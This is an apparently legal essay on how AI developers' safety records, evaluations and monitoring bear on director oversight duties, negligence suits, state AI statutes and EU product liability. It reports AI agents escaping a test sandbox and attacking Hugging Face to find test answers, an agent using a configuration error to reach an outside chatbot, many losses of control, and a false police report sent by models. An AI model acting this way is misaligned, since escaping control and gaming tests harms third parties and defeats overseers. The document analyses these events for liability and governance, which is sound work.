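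If somebody sued over a release, the court would want to see how the developer had justified it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power companies write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

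In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model from training to public release. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the three stages as research, use by staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is too weak. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the nonprofit's committee oversees them.

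For models in its scope, the Frontier Governance Framework also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. A court could learn a lot from those conditions. Suppose Dogwood's safety team had written that its 1 percent estimate assumed criminals could not run the model unsupervised for more than an hour. If the directors then received a weekly report that users were running it for days, they could not dismiss the report as vague. Boeing's directors benefited from reports that were too general to connect with the accident, and a good safety case would make that defence harder to use.

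For the same reason, a cautious lawyer might prefer the team to write that the estimate "depends on current conditions". This would satisfy the framework's wording but be of little use to the engineers or directors.

Computer logs are harder to polish than written arguments. On September 20, 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected it within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. A judge could compare times like these with what managers told the board. But a shareholder would rarely get the logs before discovery. Even then, a judge could not determine from the logs whether two and a half hours was an acceptable delay, because there are few agreed standards for AI safety.

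### Does AI change the oversight duty?

Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that AI does not change the legal standard for directors but does change how they prove they met it. Matera is mainly concerned with companies that use AI to detect fraud or legal violations, where software may determine which problems directors hear about. Directors are not liable just because the software missed something, but they may be liable if they learn that the monitoring itself is failing and do nothing. An unexplained fall in alerts can be as worrying as a sudden rise.

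AI developers use software to monitor their models. OpenAI acknowledged that the software monitoring its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations" involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If directors at any developer were told beforehand that some dangerous tests were unmonitored, they would have received the kind of warning Matera describes.

Matera thinks judges can avoid technical questions by asking whether directors had the system tested and reviewed it periodically. But while a judge can count the validation reports, someone with technical knowledge has to say whether the tests could have caught the problem. Matera also expects minutes and documented reviews to become more important as evidence, which would increase the reward for producing them whether or not the tests were any good.

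Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, calls a company's decision to build or deploy AI a "Caremark event". This is sensible advice about when to set up reporting, since a reporting system that starts after release may be too late. But it overstates the law, because the business judgment rule covers the decision itself, and an oversight claim still requires bad faith.

The Stanford post makes a bolder argument about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system changes how it improves itself, gets better at doing so, and operates with little human checking. A company might switch off permanent logs to save money, or let the system deploy its own code without approval. The post argues that losing control in this way is a deliberate choice, and that this makes bad faith easier to prove.

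The argument is weakest in showing that the directors made the choice. Engineers who switch off a log act deliberately, but that does not show that the directors knew. Even if they knew, they might have decided that fuller monitoring cost too much, and judges usually defer to decisions about cost. The post largely concedes this. It notes that no court has treated the controllability of such systems as a central risk, and that shareholders lost a similar oversight claim over the SolarWinds hack. Its strongest case is one in which directors approve a specific design after advisers tell them it would make the system impossible to monitor.

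The post therefore urges companies' lawyers to present the subject to the board as a matter of safety and legal compliance. But it also observes that a board has a governance problem if nobody told it about California's law, and "a bad faith problem" only if it knew about the law and ignored it. A lawyer who cared only about protecting the directors might therefore decide to tell them less. That would be a personal risk for the lawyer, because a general counsel is an officer and also has an oversight duty.

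Self-improving systems could also make any of these claims harder to prove. Dogwood's shareholder has a review, a memo and a vote to argue about, but if each version of a system overwrites the history of the one before, nobody may be able to reconstruct what the system did or what its developers could have known.

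## Negligence, safety statutes and AI developers' records

The hospitals that criminals attacked using Dogwood's model can sue the company for negligence, and so can a patient who was harmed when the computers failed. The patient has the stronger claim, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence.

Dogwood would probably reply that the criminals caused the harm, but a court can still hold a company liable for failing to guard against a crime it should have foreseen. The jury would then have to decide how a reasonable AI developer behaves, with little precedent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss several claims, including negligence, over a suicide that a parent blamed on a chatbot, according to National Law Review. The ruling did not settle what the developer should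 have done.

### Where a standard of care could come from

Both sides would look first at what other developers do. If Dogwood's rivals usually test a model for ten weeks and Dogwood took two, the hospitals' lawyer would emphasize the difference. But developers keep much of how they test secret, so the lawyer might learn about it only in discovery. If Dogwood's rivals also tested for two weeks, the jury could still find, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole industry had been too slow to adopt reasonable precautions.

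Dogwood's published safety framework would also matter, because courts generally let a jury see a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care. Breaking those rules is not automatically negligent, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. But if Dogwood promised tests with a full set of tools and then skipped them, it would have to explain why. Following the framework would help Dogwood less if the promises in it were weak.

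*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal weight because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely common practice. Its main example is guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which suggests that developers make a plan for halting any system that poses an unacceptable risk. Many leading developers did not appear to have such a plan, and the paper concludes that they may already be in breach of their duty of care.

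This argument is right about what a jury may consider, but it overstates liability. NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for fairness, so jurors might well find its advice reasonable. But NIST tells companies to apply its framework as suits their needs and resources, which gives them a lot of discretion. A plan is also less specific than the radio in *The T.J. Hooper*. And a developer is liable for lacking a plan only if having one would have prevented the injury. If Dogwood's managers would have released the model even with a plan, the hospitals would need to show that a reasonable developer would not have released it.

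Expert witnesses would have to connect these general standards to Dogwood's model. Many of the people who know most about testing advanced models work for developers or for evaluators whom developers pay, so each side would attack the other's experts as biased. An expert could sometimes repeat the test, which is an advantage over medical cases. If Dogwood kept the model and the test logs, an expert could check whether two more weeks of testing would have revealed the danger. But an expert working three years later would have better tools and know about the attack, so the result might overstate what Dogwood could have discovered at the time.

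### One evaluation used in three ways

Suppose that, before the release, Dogwood's safety team had the model try to break into 20 simulated networks. It got into six, including two that copied hospital systems. In its report, the team called the existing safeguards adequate but listed one further option, checking the identity of anyone using the model for security work. The team thought these checks would cost $10 million in lost sales and halve the 1 percent chance of a major attack, but Dogwood did not adopt them.

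Dogwood's lawyer would present the report as proof of diligence, because it shows that the company looked for the danger before anyone was harmed, built safeguards and estimated the remaining risk. A developer that ran no such test would have no basis for calling its safeguards adequate.

The hospitals' lawyer would use the same report to prove that the attack was *foreseeable*, because Dogwood's own testers had watched the model break into two imitation hospitals.

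The lawyer would then cite the identity checks as *a precaution that was available and not taken*. A major attack would cost $4 billion, so lowering its probability from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would prevent an expected loss of $20 million. That is twice what the checks would have cost, so under the Hand formula Dogwood should have adopted them. If the probability was 10 percent, as the dissenting researchers estimated, halving it would have prevented an expected loss of $200 million.

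Dogwood could answer that identity checks would not have prevented this attack because the criminals would have used stolen identities. It could also challenge the $4 billion figure. But it could not plausibly say that nobody had thought of identity checks.

The report's value to Dogwood depends mostly on what the company did after reading it. If Dogwood had adopted the checks and the criminals had got past them with forged passports, the same page would be some of its best evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore ask testers to report capabilities in writing and discuss remedies by phone. That would remove one piece of evidence, but the hospitals' expert could still suggest identity checks, which are a fairly obvious precaution.

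### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida has already tried to use a developer's records in these ways. On June 1, 2026, it sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, over suicides, shootings and other harms that it blames on ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence and defective design. On negligence, the state alleges that OpenAI designed an unsafe product, tested it inadequately and failed to warn people about the risks.

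To prove knowledge, Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida concludes that the company had known about the danger for years. But OpenAI can quote the report too, because it also described there its attempts to reduce the problem and wrote that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content.

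The allegations about testing concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release and replaced months of necessary safety testing with one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The state quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. It also says the team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted that the process was "squeezed". OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

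If Florida proves this, it will have good evidence of a poor process, but it must still connect the process to the injuries. The complaint names five people who used GPT-4o, and neither of the men accused in the killings at two Florida universities is among them. Florida also cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", which concerned an update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. Longer testing in spring 2024 could not have caught a fault introduced a year later, though it might have revealed related ones.

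Florida says OpenAI failed to take the precaution of following its own scientists' advice. In the count on defective design, the state lists following that advice, and keeping the safety research teams that OpenAI dissolved, as a "reasonably feasible" alternative design. This argument fits negligence better than product liability, where a court would normally consider a particular design feature, such as the age checks that Florida mentions elsewhere. National Law Review also expects developers to argue that the usual tests for a defective design don't fit, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming.

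Much of the complaint's account of OpenAI's management comes from journalists, especially a long *New Yorker* article. Two episodes in that account concern written records. In December 2022, Altman allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4. The directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. After the board fired and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, outside investigators examined his conduct. According to the complaint, nobody wrote a report of the findings, so neither Florida nor Altman has one to support their side.

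### California v. OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

California's suit, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an isolated environment, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The models found a way onto the internet. About 700 AI agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets.

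OpenAI acknowledged in an August 26 report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have foreseen this and whether it had misled the public about its precautions.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new security flaws and act deceptively, but removed their usual protections and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

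Testing for dangerous capabilities is usually evidence of care, but here the test itself created the danger. OpenAI had a sensible reason to remove the protections, since testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the more dangerous the model might be, the more securely a reasonable developer would isolate it during the test. OpenAI therefore could not answer California's complaint just by listing the evaluations it had completed.

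California relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that the public shares. It did not plead negligence. Under the Unfair Competition Law, OpenAI's published safety documents could themselves be the violation if OpenAI used them to tell customers that it tested dangerous models under strict control when it did not. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

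According to California, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference does not by itself prove deception, because the undisclosed incidents might have been minor, or OpenAI might never have suggested that the 27 were a full count. OpenAI's records should show whether either is true, but California says it has struggled to get them. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

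OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Pusateri's second point has some support. Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that models from more than one developer have acted without human control, for example by sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. If this is true, OpenAI is not unusual, but a court could still find that every developer was careless. OpenAI would do better to show that its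 competitors had taken no better precautions because none were practical.

OpenAI has since said it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The rule on later safety measures would limit how a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case could use these changes as evidence.

California wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improper gains, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 of them would total only $400,000. If a judge instead counted each misleading statement to a customer, the total could be far larger.

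### What the state statutes require

These lawsuits concern particular past harms, whereas three state laws now require developers to create safety records in advance. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

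SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so a company that described a weak procedure and followed it would largely comply, while one that skipped a step in a demanding procedure it had described could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can seek that penalty. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Such employees may be the best check on these documents, because the law does not require a regular outside audit and lets companies redact trade secrets and security details. Companies must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator or a plaintiff could ask for it.

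Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger to life. Losing control of a model counts as one only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the 80 incidents that California describes could therefore fall outside the duty to report.

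New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have made courts judge the release decision itself. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's, so the final law mostly regulates what companies write, publish and report.

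Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires more checking. In July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028, and their value will depend on what the auditors examine. If Dogwood's framework promises two weeks of testing and Dogwood tests for two weeks, an auditor who checks only whether it kept the promise will find nothing wrong, even if a competent test takes ten weeks. An auditor who reads the results and interviews the testers has a better chance of noticing that the testing was too short. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditors will also have a reason to be lenient.

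None of these laws would decide the hospitals' negligence case. Complying with a safety statute does not normally prove reasonable care, because the legislature may have set only a minimum. Violating one can count heavily against a defendant if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If Dogwood promised a cyberattack test in its framework and skipped it, the hospitals would argue that SB 53 was meant to prevent this kind of harm. Dogwood would answer that the legislature wanted transparency and left enforcement to the attorney general.

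### Disclosure and presumed defects in the European Union

A new EU product liability directive gives injured people more help with evidence. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A file showing that Dogwood thought hard about safety would therefore be no defence by itself.

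Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injuries, damage to private property and lost personal data. The hospital chain could not claim, but an injured patient could.

The patient would first have to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A court could then order Dogwood to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If Dogwood withheld its evaluation, the court would have to presume that the model was defective unless Dogwood proved otherwise. Under the directive, the court would also have to presume a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

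The disclosure rule punishes a company for hiding an evaluation, but it can't make the company disclose one it never ran. Another rule partly covers this gap by requiring the court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Avoiding tests also does little to help a developer use the directive's defence for undiscoverable defects, because in countries that allow it, the defence depends on what science could have revealed at the time, not on what the developer knew.

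Kierans and colleagues noted that the EU abandoned a separate AI liability directive in 2025, and thought this left it unclear whether claimants could still get documents about high-risk systems. The product liability directive settles that question for injured individuals, but not for businesses such as Hugging Face.

### Safe harbours for developers

Some legislators want to give developers more certainty by protecting those that follow a set procedure. Two bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches.

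The federal RISE Act, proposed by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish and update technical documents about its model, including its known failures and appropriate uses. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or lied. Dogwood could not use this defence against the hospitals, because the criminals were not professionals using AI to serve clients.

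A company could easily earn this protection with a poor review. Suppose two companies each sell an AI system that reads X-rays. One runs 10,000 tests and publishes the 40 types of error it finds. The other runs 100 tests and publishes two. Both have disclosed everything they know, so both would probably qualify unless a judge thought running only 100 tests was reckless. The first company's list would help doctors far more but would also put off more customers.

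Under California's SB 813, private organisations approved by the state would have set safety standards and certified developers that met them. A developer could have used its certificate to help show that it had taken reasonable care. A poor review would protect a developer only if the certifier accepted it. This design is better if the certifiers are competent and independent, but developers would look for the most lenient one. The state would need to withdraw approval from lax certifiers before developers they had certified caused a disaster, and it might have trouble identifying those certifiers in time.

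Kierans and colleagues propose a third approach, in which a federal body certifies developers and the law limits certified companies' liability. They take the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps American nuclear operators' liability for radiation accidents. But a nuclear plant cannot operate without a federal licence, so the operators protected by that cap are also subject to compulsory inspection. A voluntary AI certificate would need equally demanding inspections to justify the same protection. A cap also leaves others to bear the losses above it. If Dogwood's cap were $500 million and the attack cost $4 billion, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the difference.

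| Proposal | What earns protection | Would a poor review earn it? |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publishing documents about the model and its known failures | Often, unless the developer was reckless or lied |
| SB 813 | A certificate from a private organisation approved by the state | Only if the certifier was lax |
| Kierans and colleagues' proposal | A certificate from a federal body | Only if the body inspected badly |

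### Does fuller documentation lower a developer's exposure?

Kierans and colleagues argue more broadly that thorough safety documentation makes a responsible developer's models safer and reduces its liability. If so, companies would have a selfish reason to keep good records. The evidence comes from nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity, not from lawsuits against AI developers.

The most direct example comes from the nuclear industry. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records could greatly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This is evidence of what professionals expect, but it does not compare outcomes for companies with good and bad records. They also describe how Japan's nuclear industry kept up formal compliance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while overlooking "uncomfortable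 knowledge", and its extensive paperwork did not make anyone deal with the danger.

In aviation, companies must document how they develop software, and regulators can audit the documents. That probably makes the records more reliable, but it also means we can learn little from aviation about records that a company keeps voluntarily and nobody checks.

The health care example partly supports the opposite conclusion. When a doctor using AI makes a mistake, the patient may be unable to tell whether the doctor or the software was at fault. Better records would help establish this, but if they show that the software was at fault, the developer will pay more than if the cause had stayed unknown. That is good for the patient and the doctor, but it is not the benefit that Kierans and colleagues promise developers.

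They also warn that developers that acknowledge catastrophic risks and publicly commit to standards expose themselves to negligence claims if they don't follow through. Florida's use of the GPT-4 report is an early example of a plaintiff turning a developer's candour against it.

Whether documentation helps therefore depends on how often a company acts on what it finds. Suppose Dogwood faces a $100 million claim. If it never evaluated its model, it has a 50 percent chance of losing, for an expected cost of $50 million. If it evaluated the model and took the recommended precaution, the chance falls to 20 percent and the expected cost to $20 million. If it evaluated the model and ignored the recommendation, the chance rises to 80 percent and the expected cost to $80 million. With these invented figures, evaluating models lowers Dogwood's expected liability only if it acts on more than half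 of the recommendations.

The calculation leaves out the main benefit of acting on an evaluation, which is fewer attacks and fewer lawsuits, and it leaves out punitive damages, which would make ignoring a recommendation more expensive. Both strengthen the case for acting, but a company that expects to release its models whatever the testers find still has a legal reason to limit how thoroughly they test.

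Kierans and colleagues recognise the danger of superficial compliance. They want NIST to publish templates for practices that show "genuine organizational learning", but a company could copy these templates as easily as any others. Their proposal for independent safety boards with the power to stop development is more promising, because a decision to delay a profitable model is much harder to fake than a completed form.
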